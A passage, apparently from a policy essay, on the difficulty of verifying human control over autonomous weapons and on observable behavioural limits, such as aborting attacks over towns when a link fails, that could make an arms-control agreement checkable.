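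Both versions are difficult to verify. Crootof noted in 2015 that outsiders could not agree on how autonomous even a well-known weapon was, South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry robot. A wrecked drone may show that its software could choose a target, but not whether someone had approved the choice before the link failed. The attacking army's records could show this, but they would also reveal where its operators were looking and how well its sensors worked.

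Negotiators could make the looser version easier to check by adding limits on behaviour that others can observe. They might forbid weapons from searching for their own targets over towns, or require a drone that loses its link there to abandon the attack. The defender would often know when it had jammed a drone and could see where the drone went next. Under such a rule, Ukraine could have alleged a specific violation after the attack on Kyiv in December 2026, though Russia could have replied that its drones had crashed.
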